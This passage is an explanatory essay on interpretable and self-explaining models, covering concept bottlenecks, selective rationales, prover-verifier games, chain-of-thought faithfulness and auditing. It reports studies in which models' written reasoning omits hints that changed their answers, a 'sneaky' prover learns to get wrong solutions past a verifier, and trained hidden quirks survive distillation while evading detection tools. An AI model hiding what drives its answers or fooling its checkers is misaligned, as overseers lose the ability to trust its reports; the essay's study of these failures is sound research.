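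The residual also matters more than you would expect from its share of the score. Madsen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without it. The concept contribution rose to 100% by definition, but the model's loss was much higher throughout, and it scored about 31% on HellaSwag, compared with 36% for the version with a residual. This is the most direct evidence that forcing everything through concepts hurts performance, even when most of the concepts have no names. To save memory, the unknown concepts share only 256 independent directions out of 4,096, so they cannot reproduce everything in the hidden state.

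Guide Labs found that removing the residual from the finished 8B model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is encouraging, but the unknown concepts were still active. A stricter test would remove both the residual and the unknown concepts, then measure the model's accuracy with the named concepts alone.

### What chose the concepts?

Even if named concepts supplied the whole score, the split would explain only the last step. It can show that "tennis" made "racket" more likely, but not why the model activated "tennis". The prompt may have mentioned Wimbledon, or the word "court" may have activated the concept by mistake. The 32 layers that determine this activation are as opaque as those of an ordinary language model. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that the entire model is understandable.

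Steerling-8B also comes with two post-hoc explanations of its output. The first estimates how much each word of the prompt mattered by gradually changing a hidden token into that word and adding up the effects on the output. Hidden tokens appeared throughout the model's training, so they are a more natural starting point than the blank inputs often used with other models. The second finds training texts similar to the output, but similarity doesn't show that those texts caused it.

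Steering partly tests whether the concepts affect the model's behaviour. The team added a concept's direction to the hidden states while the model was writing, and a language model rated the text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and how well it read. After pretraining, steering scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality, while naming the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the team steered towards them. Training the model to respond to steering raised its scores to 1.25 and 1.06, but the combined score was still slightly below the one from the earlier prompting test.

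A user can also remove a concept's contribution just before the output, as Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* describes. This changes the scores by exactly the amount in the split, provided the residual stays fixed, because recalculating it would restore what the user had removed. Removing "tennis" does not guarantee that the model stops using information about tennis, since other known concepts, the unknown concepts or the residual may also carry it.

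A post on the forum site GreaterWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts causing its decisions. The objection is too strong for the final step, where changing an activation does change the scores. It is more persuasive for the earlier layers, because the concept layer computes its activations from a hidden state that already determines the output. The model could therefore select a word first and activate suitable concepts as a by-product.

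Outsiders can investigate this because the model's weights are public. *Can You See What's Inside?*, from the Japanese company Classmethod, describes how one of its engineers ran the model on a desktop machine. But Guide Labs didn't release the training code, which makes it much harder for others to repeat the scaling study or train the missing matched comparison model.

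## Do models that state their reasons in words lose accuracy?

Steerling-8B explains a word by listing concepts with numbers attached. Other models give their reasons as ordinary text, which needs no library of concepts. Some select a few words of the input and predict from those alone, while others write out their reasoning before answering.

### Predicting from selected words

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, combined two networks. A generator reads the whole text and gives each word a mark zₜ, which is 1 to keep the word and 0 to drop it. An encoder then predicts from the kept words, called the rationale. Nobody tells the generator which words are right. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the selection:

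λ₁ Σₜ zₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The first sum counts the kept words, and the second counts the switches between kept and dropped words. Three adjacent words in the middle of a review cause two switches, while three scattered words cause six. With λ₂ = 2λ₁, the team's usual setting, the penalty is 7λ₁ for the adjacent words and 15λ₁ for the scattered words, so training favours phrases.

On beer reviews, the generator kept 7% to 14% of the words, and 80% to 96% of those came from sentences about the quality the model was rating, such as smell. When the model predicted all the ratings together, its error was close to that of an encoder that read the full text.

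The two networks are hard to train together because keeping a word is all or nothing, so training has to try out random selections. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, avoid this with a method called FRESH:

1. An ordinary classifier learns the task from full texts, and a post-hoc method scores how much each word mattered to it.
2. An extractor keeps the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring passage, up to a fixed share of the text.
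3. A new classifier learns the task from the extracted words alone.

The guarantee holds even if the scores from the first step explain the first classifier badly, because the final classifier receives only the extracted words. The table shows F1 averaged over the classes for the best variant of each method.

| Task | Text kept | Full text | FRESH | Lei and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
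| Sentiment of single sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Results of medical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Questions about a passage | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

FRESH loses 1 to 5 points on four of the tasks and 9 points on the single-sentence task. Those sentences average 17 words, so the classifier receives only three or four words of each.

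Jain and colleagues also asked people to do the classifier's task using only extracts from the text. People got the sentiment right for 92% of film reviews with FRESH's extracts, compared with 84% with random ones. On questions about a passage, they scored 69% with FRESH's extracts, 65% with random ones and 87% with extracts chosen by people. The classifier lost almost no accuracy on the question task, although its extracts helped people little more than random ones did.

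### When the choice of words gives away the answer

Selection offers what *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) calls "certification of exclusion", meaning that unselected words cannot contribute to the prediction. This holds for the final classifier, but the selector reads the whole text, and its choice of words can carry information about the ones it leaves out. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes an extreme case in which the selector keeps the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The classifier can then be perfectly accurate by checking which position was kept. In an example from *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019), a comma stands for one class and a full stop for the other. This is leakage, as in a concept bottleneck, because the kept words signal the class without explaining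 the prediction.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* also measured how preventing such codes affects accuracy. On short texts about the appearance of beers, a classifier that read the full text was 87.1% accurate, and Lei and colleagues' method was 81.4% accurate. Accuracy rose to 87.0% when the selector first predicted the label from the full text and then used that prediction to choose words. However, this selector left out most of the evidence. A separate classifier trained on the words it left out was 85.8% accurate, compared with 83.1% for one trained on the words left out by a random selection.

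The remedy was to add a third network that predicts the label from the unselected words, and to train the selector to make those predictions fail. The score from the unselected words fell to 73.6%, and the main model's accuracy fell to 85.3%. In this case, the model with almost no loss of accuracy had the least informative rationales, and better rationales came with a 1.7-point loss.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, checked existing methods for such signals. They trained a classifier to guess a model's decision from only the positions of the selected words. On film reviews, the classifier was right 69% of the time for Lei and colleagues' method and 54% for FRESH, where chance is 50%. On news topics, the figures were 41% and 35%, where chance is 25%. Training the parts separately seems to weaken the signal on these tasks without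 removing it. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the test does not prove that the models use the signal.

Larger networks can make the problem worse. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested Lei and colleagues' design with BERT, a language model from 2018, in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*. For 48% of the beer reviews, the prediction was correct even though the rationale contained at most a fifth of the words people had marked as relevant, and at least 30% of it was punctuation or words such as "the" and "of". They trace this to BERT's last layers, which represent all the words in a sentence by very similar numbers, so the selector can hardly distinguish them. Their method selects words in earlier layers and discards irrelevant ones as it goes. It improved agreement with the human marks by up to 17% over earlier methods that used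 such language models.

### Training solutions that people can check

Models that write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, often lose no accuracy, and they are usually more accurate on problems with several steps. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports an exception in forecasting which research ideas would succeed. Models that learned from examples to write reasons first were at most 37.5% accurate. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, raised this to about 71%, still below a model trained to answer directly. In one run, the model stopped writing reasons.

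Models can also lose accuracy when their reasoning must be easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues studied this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), using models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics problems. They first rewarded a model only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging such solutions.

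The team then trained two models against each other. The prover writes solutions, and a verifier, built with about a thousandth of the computing, estimates whether each one is correct. Each round has two phases:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using the prover's work from earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.

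The sneaky solutions become training data for the next verifier, so the same trick stops working.

To test the result, 75 people made almost 16,000 judgments of solutions, with a limit of 45 seconds each. By the last round, they judged the helpful solutions about as accurately as those from before reinforcement learning. The prover had also become more accurate, but its gain was only half that from training on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracies at 60% for this prover and 80% with training on correctness alone.

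Part of the loss of accuracy comes from the reward. In the version that worked best, a correct helpful solution that scored 1.2 above its batch's average earned 1.2, but any solution below the average earned −1, even if it was correct. Training therefore steered the prover away from correct methods that the verifier could not follow. The same network also learned to write wrong solutions, and the team suspects that this made its helpful ones less accurate late in each round.

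The result also depended on the verifier's size. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read, and one with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable. The team did not rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause.

### Separating solving from explaining

Kirchner and colleagues thought their estimate of the tax might be too pessimistic, because the same text had to solve the problem and convince the reader. They suggested having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution. Kim and Lee tried this with Llama 2, an open model from 2023. They trained a solver for correctness, froze it, and trained a translator to turn its solutions into proofs that a smaller verifier could check.

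| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the rewriting reduced accuracy very little, although it requires running a second model. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the proofs easier to check. The size of the gap to the ordinary game is also uncertain, because that game's prover could not reason before writing its proof.

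This design avoids the loss of accuracy because the translator, which writes the readable text, doesn't have to find the answer. Suppose the solver finds a number by trial and error, and the translator presents the same number as the result of a short piece of algebra. A reader can check the algebra and rightly accept the answer, but learns nothing about how the solver found it. The algebra is a post-hoc explanation of the solver. Kirchner and colleagues likewise distinguish legible text, which lets a reader verify a solution whatever computation produced it, from an explanation of the model, which describes that computation even when the computation is wrong. A checkable proof is enough for a mathematics problem, but an applicant who wants to know why a lender's model refused a loan needs a description of the model's computation.

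Researchers have not settled on a way to measure how easy a model's stated reasons are to check. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that earlier studies defined this inconsistently and often used people or strong models as judges. A text can look coherent to a strong model but skip a step that a weaker reader needs.

### What written reasoning leaves out

A model's answer depends partly on its written reasoning, because the model reads its own earlier text as it writes the next word. But the model also reads the prompt directly, so information can affect the answer without passing through the stated reasons. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning of Claude models short or inserted mistakes into it, and the effect on the answers varied considerably between tasks. Lyu and colleagues removed the direct route from prompt to answer for some problems by having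 a model translate the question into a program, then running the program to get the answer. This works only for problems that can be stated in code, and the translation step remains opaque.

Researchers often look for omissions by asking a model a question, then asking it again with a hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is C". If the answer changes to C, the hint influenced it, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint. Using this method, Yanda Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that the reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

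*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of these cases. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency least often (35.5%), followed by hints that gave a user's or expert's opinion (53.9%). A model's family and training predicted its acknowledgment rate better than its size did.

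These percentages depend on how researchers classify the cases and, even more, on which text they search. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. In a keyword search, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint but only 28.6% of the final answers did, so someone who reads only the answer will usually miss the acknowledgment. A keyword can also match a passage that mentions a hint without presenting it as a reason.

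Models omit hints from their stated reasoning much less often when the hints take more computation to use. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models. All of them sometimes followed simple hints without mentioning them, and the highest rate was ten times the lowest. When using the hint took several steps of computation, little of its influence went unmentioned, except in Qwen3.5-122B. A model can copy a suggested answer without writing anything about it, but it has to write out the steps when it can't reach the answer without them.

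Planted hints test only for influences that a researcher thought of. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) instead changes details of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's explanation predicts the effect. It found examples of reasoning that gave no false reasons but left out important parts of the decision, so a reader could not have predicted what the model would do. These individual examples do not show how common the problem is.

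Rewarding correct answers does not reliably fix these omissions. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that a model trained this way may write reasoning that nobody can verify or that has little effect on its answer. A correct answer also does not show that the reasoning is faithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measured unfaithfulness at the answer step and over the whole text, and neither had a consistently clear link with whether the answer was right. Unfaithfulness at the answer step did rise with the model's uncertainty about the answer, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.80.

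## What can an auditor conclude from a self-explaining network?

An auditor who can't rely on a model's stated reasons may build a readable copy of the model and study that instead. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against using such copies when decisions have serious consequences. A copy that always matched the original would make the original unnecessary. If the copy matches only 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and a person who can't tell which ones can't trust the explanations or the model they describe.

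The second half of this argument is weaker if the auditor can run both models on the same case, because the auditor can then see any disagreement. But the auditor still can't tell whether two models that agree do so for the same reason. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that the model gave weight to race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and that race is correlated with age and criminal history. The linear model could therefore have given weight to race even if COMPAS never used it.

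An auditor can examine a self-explaining network without building a second model to imitate it, but can read only part of the network directly. In a concept bottleneck model for knee X-rays, that part is the final formula, which turns concept scores into a prediction. The auditor can't tell from the formula whether the "bone spur" unit responds to bone spurs.

### Faults that a copy can find

A copy of an opaque model can still show an auditor where to look. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) train two additive models on the same data, one to reproduce an opaque model's risk scores and the other to predict the actual outcomes. Because both are sums of curves, an auditor can subtract one from the other, feature by feature, and see where the opaque model assigns more or less risk than the outcomes support.

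They first tried this on scores whose inputs were known. For a simple formula that predicts weapon possession, the copy recovered the three correct weights and gave the other features zero weight. For a Chicago police score, the team gave the copy 16 features, and its predictions depended only on the eight that the police said they used.

On COMPAS, the number of earlier offences had similar effects in the two additive models, but the copy assigned more risk to women and less to men than the outcomes supported. Tan and colleagues treat such differences as leads to investigate, because they have several possible causes. For example, only 19% of the people in the data were women, and COMPAS may use information that the data lack. Missing information is a likely explanation, because none of their copies, including an opaque one, had a root-mean-square error much below 2 on the 10-point COMPAS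 scale.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) replies to Rudin more generally. Human experts often give explanations that don't match how they reached a judgment, and people rely on them anyway. An approximate explanation can still help a doctor predict what a system will do or notice when it is wrong. In one study the paper cites, radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when they could see which areas of the image had influenced the system.

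But Hatherley and colleagues give an example that shows the limits of this defence. A manager rejects a proposal and blames the budget, but is really worried about losing influence. The budget may be a good reason to reject the proposal, but finding more money would not change the decision. Similarly, an applicant who pays off a debt because of an inaccurate explanation could find that the decision stays the same.

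The defence also assumes that everyone wants the explanation to be right. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) accepts that post-hoc explanations help people who share a goal, such as a team debugging its own model. But it finds them of very limited use when the parties' interests conflict, because even simple models on simple datasets allow several different explanations and there is no way to establish which is correct.

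### Which audits need every case?

How closely a copy must match the original model depends on what the auditor wants to show. One example is enough to show that a lender's model treats men and women differently. The auditor can use a poor copy to guess where the model might do this, then submit two applications to the original that differ only in sex. If the decisions differ, the auditor has that example, regardless of the copy's errors.

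To estimate how often the model makes a certain mistake, the auditor needs a random sample of cases and the original model's answers, and a copy of the model adds little. To establish that the model *never* uses a person's sex, the auditor needs either a copy that matches the model on every possible case or a view of the full computation. Verifying that a language model will never help with a particular crime requires the same. Explaining why the model refused one person requires only one explanation, but it must be faithful to the model's computation.

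Explanations can reduce the number of cases an auditor has to test. *XAudit* (2022) studies auditors who check whether a model is sensitive to a feature, and finds counterfactual explanations extremely helpful. A counterfactual is a similar case that would have received the opposite answer. For a linear classifier, the nearest counterfactual changes each feature in proportion to its weight. If it leaves sex unchanged, sex has no weight, so one truthful counterfactual can show whether the model is sensitive to sex for every applicant. One counterfactual is not enough for a neural network with many regions, because a feature that is irrelevant in one region may matter in another.

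### Why ordinary tests miss rare cases

Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants, of whom 50 are over 70. A copy that agrees with the lender's model on everyone except those 50 has a fidelity of 99.5%. A random test of 1,000 applicants would include only about five people over 70. Even if the copy agreed with the model on all five, the true disagreement rate for that group could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, the auditor would need to test about 300 applicants over 70 and find no disagreements.

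This example uses the proportion in the COMPAS data, where 0.5% of people were over 70, or at most about 35 out of fewer than 7,000. Tan and colleagues found that the copy and the outcomes diverged for this group, but the group was too small for them to tell why.

Distillation has the same weakness. If an opaque model misbehaves on one input in 100,000 and the student learns from 50,000 random inputs, there is a 61% chance that none of those inputs triggers the misbehaviour. The student may look harmless because it failed to learn the behaviour the auditor was looking for.

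Measures of explanation quality are usually averages, and some are unreliable even as averages. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, propose adding up the feature effects that an explanation describes and measuring how well the total predicts the model's output on new data. They also deliberately damaged explanations to test which quality measures would detect it. A common measure called infidelity failed to detect a scrambled explanation, and two measures that reward simplicity gave the damaged version a better score.

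### Hidden behaviours that survive copying

Distillation can also pass on a behaviour and make it harder to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied this with model organisms, which are models trained to have a known quirk. The quirks were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military conversations. The team used seven training methods to build 61 such models from two small language models of about a billion parameters, then distilled 96 student models from models with these quirks.

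Within each family, the team adjusted training so that the models showed the quirk about equally often. Differences in how easy the quirks were to find should therefore come mainly from how the models learned them. One of the four tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal numbers. The prompts in this test were unrelated to the quirk.

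The oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models but only 16.3% of the time in students of those models. Among the students, the rate was 28.9% when the teacher had learned from example conversations and 5.6% when it had learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The other three tools, which the team ran on only some of the students, showed similar trends.

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the unnatural style of the original training texts left a recognisable trace. A student learns from its teacher's ordinary-looking answers, so it may pick up the quirk without the trace. The quirks were harmless, and each student's architecture differed from its teacher's, so the effect may differ when a company distils a large model into a smaller one of the same design.

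These students were ordinary opaque models, so the result may not hold for self-explaining ones. It does show that an unsuccessful search can be weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. Suppose half of all models have a hidden behaviour, and a tool finds it in 16.3% of those models and never raises a false alarm. If the tool finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden behaviour falls only from 50% to 46%.

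### Testing tools against known rules

An auditor can also ask a language model for its reasons, so a tool that examines the model's internals is useful only if it adds to what the model says. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such tools do, using 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, each trained to follow a different decision tree. Each model received ten facts, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and answered yes or no using one to four of them. A third of the models also learned to state the true rule after answering, a third learned to state a false rule based on other facts, and a third gave no reasons.

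The auditor was a stronger language model. It saw ten inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool, and wrote the rule it thought the model was following. Another language model then used that rule to predict the answers to 90 new inputs. The table shows how often these predictions were right.

| Information besides the ten answers | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
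|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder with gradients | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model for its reasons worked best when those reasons were true, but was slightly worse than no extra information when they were false. Gradients, which measure how strongly each fact affects the answer, and relevance patching, a refined version of the same idea, added about 3 to 6 points. No other tool added a reliable amount. When the rules used four facts, every method scored between 57% and 61%.

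To find the reason, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores that the tools assigned to each fact. With relevance patching, 56% of the variation in scores depended on whether the rule used the fact. With the logit lens, which translates a model's internal numbers into words, the figure was 2%, and nearly half of the variation depended on which fact was being scored. Most of the tools detected what the model had read rather than what it used to decide.

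The auditor had only ten examples and could not choose which inputs to test. If it could have chosen them, it could have changed the facts named in a stated reason and checked whether the answer changed. This test would expose many false reasons. The models gave their reasons after answering, so even the true reasons were post-hoc explanations. A self-explaining network cannot decide by one rule and display an entirely separate one, unless a side channel or an opaque router makes the decision.

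### Do people catch more mistakes with a readable model?

A faithful explanation may not help the person who reads it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two features or eight, and people either saw its formula or didn't. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the models made the same predictions for all but one, so any difference in behaviour came from how the team presented the model.

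People who saw a two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. They followed its predictions no more closely than people who had an eight-feature model and no formula, although following the model would have made their estimates more accurate.

The team then showed participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, even though the formula showed where the mistake came from. The second experiment, with lower prices, gave the same result.

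Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, people made their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who saw the formula corrected the mistake better than before. In the fourth, people read a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. An auditor who relies on human reviewers could therefore ask them to judge each case before they see the model, and could tell them which cases are unusual.

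*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) reports an experiment on predicting demand for bicycles. People with a readable model had an average error of 108.75, compared with 115.90 for those with an opaque one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave concept bottleneck models to 104 people playing blackjack and to 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in skin disease. With an accurate blackjack model, players chose the best move 84.6% of the time when they saw only its advice and 91.0% when they also saw its concepts, such as the value of their hand. With a less accurate model, the figures were 78.1% and 81.4%. The overall benefit of showing concepts was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042).

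Letting people correct the concepts did not significantly improve their decisions. The skin specialists were right 78.6% of the time when they made corrections and 78.0% when they didn't. Only 14 of their 93 corrections changed the model's answer. The large gains that Koh and colleagues reported came from simulated corrections. Real users often made the concepts more accurate without improving the model's answer, which suggests that the model gave the concepts different weights than people did.

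Players who corrected concepts agreed with the model more often, and Furby and colleagues think some trusted it too much. But players chose whether to make corrections, so those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### Faithful explanations that conceal the model

A company may want to explain its decisions without letting competitors copy its model. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) shows how to do this when the model is a list of rules and the company refuses any applicant who meets at least one of them. An explanation counts as faithful if it includes every condition of a rule the applicant met, so the company can add other conditions that are also true of that applicant.

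Suppose one of a model's rules refuses everyone with an income below $5,000, and 400 of 10,000 past applicants had incomes that low. The company could tell a 20-year-old in this group that the reason was "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under". That explanation is never wrong, because everyone who meets both conditions is refused. But if only 30 of the 400 are 20 or under, it shows the model's decision for 30 people instead of 400.

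The team tested this on three credit datasets with an attacker who could submit 2,000 applications. On two of them, the attacker's copy was usually less accurate than when the company revealed the full rule, and sometimes hardly better than with no explanations. LIME's explanations were not faithful in this sense. On the FICO data, they predicted refusal for 19.8% of the applicants the model would have approved.

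In the income example, though, the rule doesn't use age. When the applicant turns 21, the explanation no longer applies, but the model still refuses the loan. Zhong, Chen and Rudin point out that the company could split its rule into one for each age group without changing any decision. Even so, the applicant learns only what was enough for a refusal, not what would have to change. The explanation also gives just one reason, and the applicant may have met other rules too.

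An outside auditor who can submit test applications could check whether the explanations are ever wrong. The auditor would submit applications that meet all the conditions an explanation gives for refusal, and a single approval would disprove that explanation. If the model refused 300 such applications chosen at random, the auditor could be 95% confident that it approves fewer than 1% of all applications that meet those conditions.

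The auditor could not learn which conditions the model uses. If an explanation mentions age, the company may have added it even though the model doesn't use it. If no explanation mentions sex and the company has followed the definition, then none of the rules behind the explanations uses sex. But the auditor can't confirm from test applications alone that the company has followed the definition.

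An auditor needs private access to the whole model to rule out a forbidden condition. With that access, a regulator could read every rule and then rerun past decisions to confirm that the company uses this model. If a self-explaining network has an opaque first stage, the regulator could check everything after that stage the same way but would have to test the first stage on example inputs.

### What a developer should report

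An auditor can judge a self-explaining network only if its developer reports more than one accuracy figure. A useful report would include:

- **Accuracy** on all cases, next to an opaque model with the same data and equally careful tuning.
- **Fidelity** on new cases if the network copies another model, with a second copy of a different original as a control.
- **Coverage**, meaning the share of cases that the readable parts handle, with separate accuracy figures for those cases and the rest.
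- **Share through side channels**, measured by how much accuracy falls without the residual and any unnamed concepts.
- **Performance on rare inputs**, with the number of cases tested in each group and the margin of error.
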